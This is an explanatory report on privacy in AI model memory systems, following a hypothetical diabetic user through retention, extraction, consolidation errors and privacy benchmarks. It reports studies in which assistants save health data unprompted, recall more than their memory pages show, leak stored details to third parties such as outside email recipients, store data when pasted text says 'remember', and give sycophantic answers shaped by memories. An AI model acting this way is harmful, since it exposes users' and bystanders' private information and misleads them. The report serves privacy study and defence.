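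Suppose Mira's diagnosis is wrong, and the app edits "User has diabetes and wants sugar-free meals" to "User wants sugar-free meals". In Memory Bank, the old sentence can remain in a revision for a year. If the app instead deletes the memory and creates a new one, the old revisions become unreadable within 48 hours. Replacing the memory is therefore better for privacy than editing it, unless the developer has shortened the retention period.

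On Anthropic's platform, deleting a memory isn't enough to erase its text, because the store keeps recent versions regardless of age. If a memory rarely changes, its old text can survive well beyond 30 days. The developer has to redact each version that mentions diabetes, which blanks the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The current version of a live memory can't be redacted, so the app has to overwrite or delete the memory first.

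### How much memory helps

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory helps an assistant work with the same person over many sessions. They used a language model to simulate 100 users, each with three preferences about the assistant's behaviour, such as keeping answers to three sentences or ending with a summary. Each user worked on 20 problems from each of five sets, with one problem per session. The sets covered mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. After each session, the assistant updated its notes on the user's preferences, and the updated notes went into its prompt for the next session.

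With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the notes raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. Users had to insist on their preferences about twice a session instead of three times, and conversations were 9% shorter. An assistant given the exact preferences from the start averaged about the same, 46.3%. Mem0, a memory service that stores facts after each turn, reached 43.3%. It tended to store facts about the problem, while the notes recorded how the user liked to work.

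After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, compared with 21,748 for the full conversation history. Users solved 50.0% of the medical problems with the notes, 45.8% with no memory and 44.1% with the full history. The model often became incoherent when it received the full history.

One result contradicts Mehri and colleagues' claim that notes beat history on every measure. On the logic problems, an assistant given the last three conversations needed fewer corrections per session than the one with notes (1.68 against 1.89), although its users solved fewer problems. The comparison with the full history covers only one set of problems and one model. Newer models have since overtaken that model and may cope better with 20,000 tokens of old chat.

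A weak model can write notes that make its results worse. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, solved 35.2% of problems with memory and 36.2% without it. After being trained to write better notes, it solved 39.6%.

The simulated users refused to make progress until the assistant followed their preferences, so the test may exaggerate the benefit for real people. However, a study with 19 university volunteers also found a benefit. By the third session, coding conversations took a median of 6 turns with memory and 10 without. When the tasks mixed writing, mathematics and code, the medians were 4 and 8. Participants found the personalisation weaker across these mixed tasks, and said restating a preference worked better than relying on memory.

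The notes in this experiment were about things like bullet points and step-by-step explanations, so an app could get similar benefits while storing little sensitive information. Such notes won't be enough for Mira's restaurant search, where the useful memory is about her health.

### Scores on long-term recall

Other tests measure whether a system can find a fact in a long history. LongMemEval, a widely used one, has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each. Some answers depend on dates or on facts from several sessions. Other questions are about a fact that has changed or one the user never mentioned. In the second case, the assistant should say it doesn't know.

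Supermemory, which sells a memory service, reported a score of 94.0% in November 2026, using about 5,000 tokens per question. The results below come from Supermemory's website and from Cai and colleagues, who developed Threader.

| System | Model that answered | LongMemEval score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, no memory system | GPT-4o | 64.0% | Supermemory, from the 2024 LongMemEval paper |
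| Mem0 | GPT-5-mini | 57.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| EverMemOS | GPT-5-mini | 84.8% | Cai and colleagues |
| Threader | GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| Supermemory | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.0% | Supermemory |

The table can't show how much of the improvement since 2024 comes from memory systems, because the models that answer the questions have also improved. The three results with GPT-5-mini are easier to compare, though Cai and colleagues had an interest in Threader doing well.

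Scores for the same product can also be far apart. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* gives 94.4% for Mem0, 37 points above the result from Cai and colleagues. A different version, different settings or a stronger answering model could explain part of the gap. Mem0 acknowledges that independent results can differ widely, and in a separate post on benchmarks it warns that vendors dispute several published scores and that at least one vendor has published two different scores for itself. Developers choosing a service should test the candidates on conversations from their own app, with the same model answering each time.

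Now that scores on LongMemEval exceed 90%, researchers are turning to harder tests. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) covers agents that work on websites, with histories of 25 million to 115 million tokens. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes HaluMem, which tests for errors in extraction and updating as well as in the final answer. The same paper introduces MERIT, a test of whether an agent acts on the latest information as well as stating it correctly.

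### Stale facts

A system can retrieve the right fact and still give the wrong answer if it also retrieves an outdated version. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

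Retrieving more text did not help. In a related test with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the newest fact was always present.

The effect may be weaker for personal facts. The benchmark's newer statements often contradict common knowledge, for example by naming Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have repeated answers learned in training. Their training would have included nothing about Mira's diet. Both models are also small. Still, removing a replaced memory from the prompt, or clearly marking it as out of date, is safer than sending both versions and relying on the model to use the newer one.

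Consolidation can remove an old fact only if it detects that newer information conflicts with it, and people rarely announce that something they said months ago no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory wrong without contradicting it directly. In the main example, a user who cycles to work later asks how to recover from a broken leg, so the assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes.

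They tested each scenario with three queries:

- a direct question about whether the old fact still holds
- a request that wrongly assumes it does, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan
- an ordinary request that depends on the current facts, such as one for this week's commute

The best model got 55.2% right overall. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, so current models may do better.

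If Mira asked for help finding a company to move her furniture to Lisbon, her stored home airport would probably soon be out of date. The assistant could ask where she is flying from before booking anything. A short question is worth the interruption when a mistake could cost money or affect someone's health.

### Wrong merges

Consolidation can also damage correct memories. In Loomba and Leong's example, someone with a gluten allergy asks about cake for a friend, and Memory Bank might register the question as a contradiction and delete the memory of the allergy.

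A merge can also turn a guess into a stored fact. Suppose the service combines Mira's two memories into "User attends Northgate Clinic for diabetes treatment", which she never said. In later sessions, the assistant would treat the statement as something she had told it, and the original memories would no longer exist to show where it came from.

Memory Bank's revisions help developers find the cause of such errors. If the extracted fact was already wrong, the developer can improve the topic descriptions or examples. If the fact was right but the merged text is wrong, consolidation caused the error. The developer can then roll the memory back using the reference to the previous revision, which Memory Bank returns with each update or deletion.

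Developers can prevent some wrong merges by labelling memories (Google calls the labels metadata) and allowing only memories with exactly matching labels to merge. If the travel app labels each memory with the traveller it concerns, a friend's love of cake cannot overwrite Mira's diet, though the app still has to work out who each request is for.

### Memories that shrink as sessions grow

Extraction can miss more as conversations get longer. Cai and colleagues joined several LongMemEval sessions together to imitate long chats that wander between subjects, then ran Mem0 on them. The more sessions they joined, the fewer memories Mem0 produced and the less total text those memories contained. Accuracy also fell, because much of the information needed to answer the questions was incomplete or missing.

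Generating memories every few turns, instead of once at the end of a long session, would give the model less to read each time. This might reduce the loss, but it would require more model calls, and extraction is already expensive. To process 100,000 tokens of conversation, Mem0 sent about 231,000 tokens to a model, which cost $0.19 with GPT-4.1-mini. A-Mem, a research system, sent 2.1 million tokens, which cost $0.97.

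Threader avoids the problem by storing the original conversation instead of extracting memories from it. It divides the conversation into passages that each cover one topic and retrieves whole passages when they seem relevant. It prepared 100,000 tokens in 18 seconds without calling a language model, while Mem0 took about 21 minutes. These times don't include generating the final answer, when a passage of conversation usually takes up more tokens than a one-line memory.

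Written memories can still be better for preferences, which a user may reveal a little at a time. With GPT-5-nano answering, Threader got 63% of LongMemEval's preference questions right, while MemOS, which does write memories, got all of them right. Threader reached 97% with the more capable GPT-5-mini, so a strong enough model can often work out a preference from the original conversation.

Storing the original words also keeps more information about the user. Threader would retain everything Mira said about her diabetes, whereas an extracted memory could record only that she wants sugar-free meals.

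## Deciding what may be recorded about a person

Developers can't rely on a memory system to leave out Mira's diabetes by default. Studies of ChatGPT and its competitors show how much these assistants record when users don't change the settings.

### What ChatGPT saves by default

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT accounts. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. The memories came from 65 of the 80 accounts.

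ChatGPT created 96% of the memories unprompted. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases. A keyword search can miss requests worded differently, but in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a model to label 12,112 memories from another group of users and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6%.

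In Dash and colleagues' sample, 28% of the memories contained personal data under the GDPR, meaning information about an identifiable person, and 7% contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health or religion. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had at least one memory about it. At the time, OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

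The study also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories, though most were less intrusive than the term suggests. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. A note that Mira wants sugar-free meals would count. About one in seven recorded an emotion, such as one user's loneliness despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures how many of a memory's words also appeared in the conversation or in the user's earlier memories. A false statement could therefore score well if it used familiar words. GPT-4o judged the memories by meaning, which is more informative, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded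 files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were guesses, as when ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after one person asked for "bands like Nirvana".

The sample is too small and too specific to show what ChatGPT stores about people in general, and users willing to donate their chats may have less to hide. The study also can't show whether the participants objected to these memories or how the memories changed later answers.

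### Symptoms that become lasting facts

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An open model labelled 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information, under a broad definition that included giving one's age or job with a question about fitness. The researchers also examined 7,051 memory entries from the 766 users who had them, and found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% without an explicit request.

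Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing questions about symptoms into lasting diagnostic profiles. In one of their examples, which they altered to protect users' identities, ChatGPT responds to a question about temporary discomfort by noting that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. Months later, it could treat an old infection as a current condition.

The study's figures don't show that this is typical. Descriptions of symptoms made up 16% of the health-related conversations but only 4% of the health-related memories. The model rated about 3.6% of both conversations and memories as high or extreme risk. The study also reports that 41% of memories disclosed health information, but the model gave 82% of all memories its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health data. This suggests that the share disclosing health information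 was nearer 18%.

Developers can still reduce the risk these examples illustrate. If an app has to store a symptom, it should record when the user mentioned it and give the entry a short time to live.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories. OpenAI says the background process that replaced them more easily picks up context that users mention in passing, without being asked to remember it. Zaman and Hoque found that users' data exports no longer seemed to include individual memories, which makes the newer system harder to study in this way.

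### What users see and what assistants can recall

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five assistants without relying on exported data. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes whose values were unusual enough that a model was unlikely to guess them. The attributes covered 11 categories, including health, family, finances, location and drug use. The invented users mentioned these details in conversations about everyday tasks, such as writing emails, but never asked the assistant to remember them.

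The researchers then deleted the chat history, kept the saved memories, and looked for each attribute in three ways. They checked the memory page, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute by name. The tests ran on free accounts in June and July 2026, and the table gives the share of attributes that each method found.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any method |
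|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| Average | 21% | 23% | 42% | 49% |

On average, specific questions recovered about twice as many attributes as the memory page showed, a difference of 21 percentage points. ChatGPT stored every financial attribute and life event, and 91% of the health attributes. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but kept all the financial ones, so a low total doesn't mean an assistant avoids sensitive subjects.

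Some of the gap may come from chats that the providers had not fully deleted. ChatGPT revealed the correct detail in 35% of its answers to specific questions when its saved memories were intact, and in 27% after the researchers had deleted both the memories and the chats. Whatever the cause, users could not see everything the assistant could recall. The exact percentages are less certain because the audit used only two invented people and counted an attribute as stored if it appeared once.

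Stored details can also leave the account. When Gemini had access to email, 59 of the 83 attributes appeared at least once in messages to an outside recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The researchers had written prompts to test for such leaks, so the result shows that leaks are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

Data minimisation means keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. It is most effective before the app writes a memory, because the app can't leak what it never stored, and correcting a memory later can leave the original text in the revision history.

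### Choosing topics and barring sensitive ones

Developers can set fixed topics in advance instead of using free extraction, in which the model decides which facts seem useful. The topics have to be narrow, because Memory Bank's defaults are broad enough to include Mira's diabetes. Microsoft (2025) gives a narrower example for its Foundry service, limiting the user profile to "Food preferences for a meal planning agent". Mira's travel app could similarly store only dietary rules, seat preferences and home airport.

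Even a narrow topic can include health information. According to InfoQ (2025), Microsoft's documentation gives "allergic to dairy" as an example of a preference. Microsoft's meal-planning sample also turns on chat summaries, which are separate from the user profile. A developer who copies the sample should check that health information doesn't end up in a summary.

The main drawback of fixed topics is that the app forgets anything outside them, and the right topics differ from one user to another. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of one person who returns to recipes for months but asks only occasional questions about travel, and another who does the reverse. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 users and tested systems that skip storage for one-off sessions. When storage space was limited, a system that identified those sessions perfectly kept more of the useful information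 and did better on later tasks. Storing less can therefore improve memory as well as privacy. However, the methods they tried for identifying one-off sessions brought only small gains. With a button that lets the user mark a chat as temporary, the app wouldn't have to guess which sessions are one-offs.

Developers can also tell the extraction model what to leave out. A sample that Microsoft published in June 2026 instructs it to avoid "irrelevant or sensitive data, such as age, financial details", and anything that won't help to personalise later conversations. A version in Microsoft's documentation adds precise location. The June sample doesn't mention health, so the model could either store Mira's diabetes as useful or omit it as sensitive. A more specific instruction would be "Record dietary rules, but never the medical reason for them."

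A model may not follow such an instruction every time. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted, yet Dash and colleagues found plenty of it in saved memories. A developer can add a second check that rejects any proposed memory that names a medical condition, and test both the instruction and the check on sample conversations.

Barring categories also does little about facts that are harmless alone but identify someone in combination. A city, an employer and a spouse's first name may be enough to find a person online. Garimella used a model to assess the re-identification risk of 577 users with at least three memories each, considering all of each user's memories together. The model rated 83% of them at medium risk and 2.3% at high risk.

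### Asking before saving

An app could show Mira a proposed memory and store it only if she agrees. Zaman and Hoque suggest that the app instead save the memory and immediately display a notice such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. This interrupts the user less, but the app keeps the memory if the user misses the notice. The notice also has to appear every time, and when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice sometimes failed to appear.

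No one has measured how much either version would reduce an app's usefulness, but Dash and colleagues' data suggest how often the app would have to ask. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it saved about one memory for every 11 user messages. Asking about each one would soon become tiresome, and people might start agreeing without reading. If the app asked only about the 7% of memories that contain specially protected data, such as health information, it would ask about once in every 160 messages, but it would still need a reliable way to recognise those memories.

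If a developer instead treats the word "remember" as permission, text that the user has pasted from elsewhere can cause the app to store information. Jarin and colleagues tested this with emails and notes that contained such phrases, followed by an ordinary request to summarise or rewrite the text. The share of attributes stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude, but fell for Replika. Claude also stored email addresses and phone numbers, which it had not done before. If Mira pastes in a hotel email that says "remember to bring your prescription", she has not asked the app to store anything about her health. A confirmation request should therefore show the exact sentence that the app would save.

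### Replacing details before they leave the device

All the methods so far send Mira's original words to a server. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the user's device first replaces each sensitive detail with a label that gives its type, such as `EMAIL_1`. The device keeps a private list that links the labels to the original text. The server stores and retrieves memories with labels in place of the sensitive details, and the device restores the details before it displays the reply.

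MemPrivacy sorts information into four levels, and the user can choose which ones to hide:

- Level 1 covers ordinary preferences and habits, which stay visible.
- Level 2 covers details that identify someone, such as names and addresses.
- Level 3 covers details that could cause serious harm, such as medical and financial records.
- Level 4 covers passwords and other credentials.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with three memory services, using questions about invented users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they hid everything at level 2 and above.

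| Memory service | No protection | Labels with a type | Labels without a type | Asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 38.7% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 67.9% | 63.9% | 26.8% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

Labels with a type lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across this test and a second one. Labels without a type lowered it by 3 to 9 points, and asterisks lowered it by 8 to 42. Asterisks did badly partly because the device never restored the original details, so the system could not answer questions that asked for them. The drop with asterisks also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy an app would lose if it refused to store any private details, though these tests asked about such details more often than most users would.

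The results depend on detecting sensitive details accurately. Chen and colleagues' best detector scored 86 out of 100 on conversations packed with private information and 94 on more typical ones, so some details would still reach the server. With GPT-5.2 as the detector instead, accuracy with Mem0 fell from 67.9% to 32.2%. Their own detector took half a second to two seconds per message on a data-centre processor, and would probably be slower on a phone.

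Labels work less well when the server needs the hidden detail. If Mira asks for a hotel near `CLINIC_1`, the server can't search for one. Her device would have to send the clinic's name to the search tool, and so to the company that runs it. The developer also has to decide what happens when Mira changes phones, because the new phone can't restore her details without the list on the old one.

### Warning users about what a message reveals

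Dash and colleagues' Attribution Shield helps users reword a message before they send it. An open model predicts what memory ChatGPT might extract from the draft. If the message reveals something personal, the tool suggests a version that doesn't connect the question to the user. For example, it might replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

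The researchers tested the suggestions on about 36 real messages, comparing a model fine-tuned for the task with one given only a few examples. GPT-4o rated 94% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites, and all of the other model's, as revealing less about the user. Two of the researchers then checked ChatGPT's answers to the rewritten messages and found them as useful as before in 87% of cases for the fine-tuned model and 91% for the other. About one rewrite in ten made the answer less useful, though this is only a rough estimate from so few messages.

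The test measured immediate answers, not those in later sessions. If Mira asks "Which breakfasts are sugar-free?" instead of mentioning her diabetes, she should get a similar list. But the app may not learn that she always wants sugar-free meals, so she may have to ask again on her next trip. Attribution Shield is most useful for questions that the user doesn't want the app to remember.

The models that made the suggestions have 20 to 32 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary phone. An app would probably have to run them on a server, so the original draft would still leave Mira's device. If the developer runs that server, the tool can keep the draft from the model provider but not from the developer.

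### What to store about Mira

To decide what to keep, the developer can ask what each fact will be used for after the current session.

| What Mira mentioned | Later use | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and sugar-free meals | Choosing restaurants and in-flight meals | "User wants sugar-free meals." |
| A hotel near the Northgate Clinic on 14 May | Managing the booking, if she makes one | The hotel and date in the booking record, with no memory of the clinic |
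| A message asking her manager for leave | None | Nothing |

With these rules, the model would receive at most one memory when Mira asks for help with the message to her manager, and it would contain nothing about a clinic or a diagnosis. She would still get suitable restaurant suggestions.

The diagnosis could matter for a more specialised meal planner. Sugar-free food can contain a lot of starch, which also raises blood sugar, so "sugar-free" may not be enough for someone who manages diabetes through diet. Even then, the app can ask Mira what she needs and store a more precise rule, such as "Show the carbohydrates in each meal." If it offers advice that depends on the condition, it should explain why it needs the diagnosis and ask her permission before storing it.

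A dietary rule can still hint at a diagnosis, so the app should protect it as health information. The original conversation also still contains the word "diabetes", wherever the app or the provider stores it, so the conversation history needs a short retention period even if the app limits what goes into memory.

### Facts about other people

Users also tell assistants about their relatives, friends and colleagues. Garimella found that 703 of the 12,112 memories (5.8%) identified someone other than the user, and that 205 of the 766 users, more than a quarter, had at least one such memory. These memories included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, the behaviour of former partners, and colleagues' opinions of the user. Garimella calls the analysis, which used labels from a model, a first pass. It appears to draw on the same pool of donated data as Zaman and Hoque's study, so the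 two shouldn't count as independent evidence about ChatGPT users.

The people users mention never agreed to be in these memories and usually have no way to find out that they are. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't solve this. Mira can agree to store the fact that her mother has multiple sclerosis, but her mother still hasn't consented.

A developer can often avoid the problem by recording what a trip requires and leaving out details about the person. Suppose Mira books a holiday with her mother, who uses a wheelchair. Instead of saving "User's mother has multiple sclerosis", the app could add "Needs a step-free room" to the booking and delete that note after the trip. If they travel together often, "User sometimes needs a step-free room" would be enough for later bookings. The airline may need her mother's full name, but that belongs in the booking record, not in a memory that the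 assistant might use in an unrelated conversation.

The extraction model also has to identify whom a fact is about. Zaman and Hoque instructed their labelling model to treat a symptom as the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. With the same rule, an extraction model could record Mira's mother's illness as Mira's own, and the app could then use it to plan Mira's meals or explain her absence from work. When it isn't clear who is ill, the app should either ask or store nothing.

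## Using a memory only where it is appropriate

Storing less limits what an assistant can reveal, but the app still has to decide when to use the memories it keeps. The memory "User wants sugar-free meals" helps with a restaurant search, but it would be out of place in a message to Mira's manager and could hint at her diabetes.

### Contextual integrity and the message to Mira's manager

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how disabled people decide what an assistant should know about them, lists the elements that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions of sharing. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow inappropriate.

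| Element | Mira's first session | A draft that mentions her health |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Mira | The assistant, writing as Mira |
| Recipient | The travel app | Her manager |
| Subject | Mira | Mira |
| Type of information | Her diabetes | Her diabetes |
| Conditions of sharing | To find suitable meals | None that she agreed to |

Mira told a travel app about her diabetes so it could find suitable meals. Her manager has power over her job and doesn't need a diagnosis to approve two days off, so the draft request should leave out her health, the clinic and any guess about why she is going there.

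If Mira asked the assistant to say she had a medical appointment, it could mention the appointment but still not the diabetes. The theory doesn't require a diagnosis to be kept from everyone, and she may well want an airline's caterer to know about hers.

However, norms are hard to predict. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study in which Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to judge imagined cases of sharing. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Even a style preference can be wrong for a particular reader. Mira may like jokes in her itineraries but not in a request for leave. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem.

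### Details that reach the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models include details that a message doesn't need. It used 10 invented people with an average of 147 personal details each. In each task, the model received all of one person's details in the prompt and wrote a message to a recipient such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. Each person had about 46 tasks. A typical task needed about 7 of the details, and about 84 were inappropriate to include.

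The researchers had GPT-5 play three people with different attitudes to privacy and classify each detail as appropriate or inappropriate to use. They scored only the details that all three classified the same way, so the results leave out the most debatable cases.

In the table, the violation rate is the share of a person's details that appeared where they shouldn't have at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that a message included.

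| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Violations accumulate with use. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of a person's details after one task and 9.6% after 40. If a detail has probability p of leaking in each message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

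1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A detail with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has a 33% chance of leaking within 40 messages. A test of a single message can therefore make an assistant look much safer than it will be after a year of use.

Running every task five times raised GPT-5's leak rate from 9.6% to 25.1%. If every detail had been equally likely to leak, the rate would have reached about 40%, so some details must leak repeatedly while others rarely do. Developers can look for the details that leak repeatedly by running the same request several times.

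The models often drew on the right area of the user's life but shared too much from it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial details the office needed and 14% of those the office didn't need. Other messages leaked details from unrelated areas. One to a landlord mentioned the user's suspended nursing licence, and one to a loan officer described the user's weight loss.

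*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant can distinguish between people who may know a secret and people who may not. Assistants replied on behalf of invented users, drawing on those users' chats, emails and purchases, while another model played an acquaintance for up to ten rounds. The assistants revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations with someone who wasn't supposed to know it. They also withheld secrets in 36% of conversations with people the user had allowed to know. Direct questions led to leaks only slightly more often than casual talk about related subjects, at rates of 16.3% and 15.3%.

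Both tests counted only explicit disclosures, but a reader can often work out what a message leaves unsaid. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel through a work travel coordinator for a user with diabetes. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator could guess it from the requests for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

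To measure this, Huang and colleagues showed a second model only the incoming request and the assistant's reply, and gave it three guesses at the user's sensitive attribute. A case counted if any of five replies revealed the attribute. They subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the assistant's memory contained nothing sensitive. With a prompt about protecting privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model could still guess it in 25%, 16% and 16% respectively.

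Current models have therefore become much better at not naming a condition, but they still often hint at one. The researchers scored only tasks that could be done without meeting any need recorded in the sensitive memories, so the hints came from needs the assistant had added itself. An assistant can often meet such a need discreetly, for example by asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine. For Mira, it could ask to see the breakfast menu.

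### Facts that reveal more together

Separate facts can also combine into something that the user never said. In Mira's case, the app might hold three:

- From the first session, she has diabetes.
- From the second, she needs a hotel near the Northgate Clinic on 14 May.
- From the third, she wants 14 and 15 May off work.

Together they suggest but do not establish that Mira's appointment at the clinic on 14 May is about her diabetes. If she later pasted in a booking for 14 May with the code N7, and then a leaflet that listed N7 as the clinic's diabetes course, the history would establish the link, although neither text would do so alone. A check that rejects memories naming a medical condition would catch a memory that mentions diabetes but could let through one that contains only the booking code.

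Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether agents reveal private facts that can be inferred only by combining several sessions. They used MemJoin, a set of 288 invented cases. In one, four sessions together show that a user is repaying rent arrears at a particular centre on a particular date. The user then asks for a message to the letting office about changing a payment date. The message doesn't need to name the scheme or the centre. The researchers used three models to check that no single session revealed the secret, and required at least two of them to recover it from the full history.

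The researchers ran the cases through six memory systems, with Qwen3.5-9B writing the answers. They counted a disclosure when at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. The disclosure rate ranged from 5.9% with LangMem to 13.9% with A-Mem. It was 22.9% when the model received the original conversations, and zero when it received no history. In every condition, the researchers instructed the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

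A low disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a system protects users. LangMem supplied the service, place and date in only 60% of trials, so it often avoided disclosure by losing information. Memory systems can also make a link easier to state. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret using A-Mem, it had not done so when it worked from the full conversations.

Disclosure depends on the connections between records as well as their contents. Yang and colleagues took the names and codes that linked records and gave them a different label in each place they appeared. Comparing only cases in which all three facts remained visible, they found that disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, another of the six systems. They repeated the main test with other models and found disclosures with every system, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%.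 The largest of these models had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Memories that spoil an answer to the user

If the assistant mentions Mira's diabetes to Mira herself, nobody new learns about it, but the memory can still make the answer worse. PersistBench measures this effect. Pulipaka and colleagues put 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt, in a format modelled on consumer assistants, and then asked one question. Of their 500 cases, 200 test for leakage between areas of life, and 200 test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or balance. In the other 100, a good answer requires using a memory.

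A judging model scored each answer for misuse from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each leakage or sycophancy case ran three times and failed if any of the three answers failed. The table gives the failure rates for the eight proprietary models.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
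| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |

The ten open models included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Their leakage rates ranged from 17.5% to 91%, and their sycophancy rates from 82% to 100%. These figures are higher because the test cases were selected to be difficult and because a single bad answer out of three counted as a failure.

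Two control experiments suggest that the memories caused many of the failures. Swapping memories at random between cases cut leakage failures by a factor of 2 to 12, and removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Leakage was worst when memories about education affected answers about health, with a failure rate of 61%.

The sycophancy cases included stored opinions, claims of expertise and beliefs about the user's own identity, and average failure rates exceeded 90% for all three. Suppose the app had stored "User believes sugar-free food can't raise blood sugar", and Mira asked which breakfast would affect her blood sugar least. A sycophantic answer would recommend a sugar-free pastry instead of pointing out that the starch in it can raise blood sugar too.

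*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that bring up personal facts needlessly. Its 1,700 questions cover 20 users with long conversation histories. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, so there is no reason to mention food in the answer.

GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding inappropriate personal references when it had no memories. Its score fell to 77.6 with simple retrieval, 48.2 with Mem0 and 38.0 with MemU, which builds a more detailed picture of the user. A model without memories has few personal details to mention, so the differences between memory systems are more informative than the first score. Scores that also covered sycophancy and repetitive answers fell by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and memory system.

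Hu and colleagues identified two causes. The memory systems returned entries even when none were relevant, and the models then gave them too much weight. Per token, the models paid more than twice as much attention to the memories as to the question. (Attention here is a number that determines how strongly each token influences the next one the model writes.)

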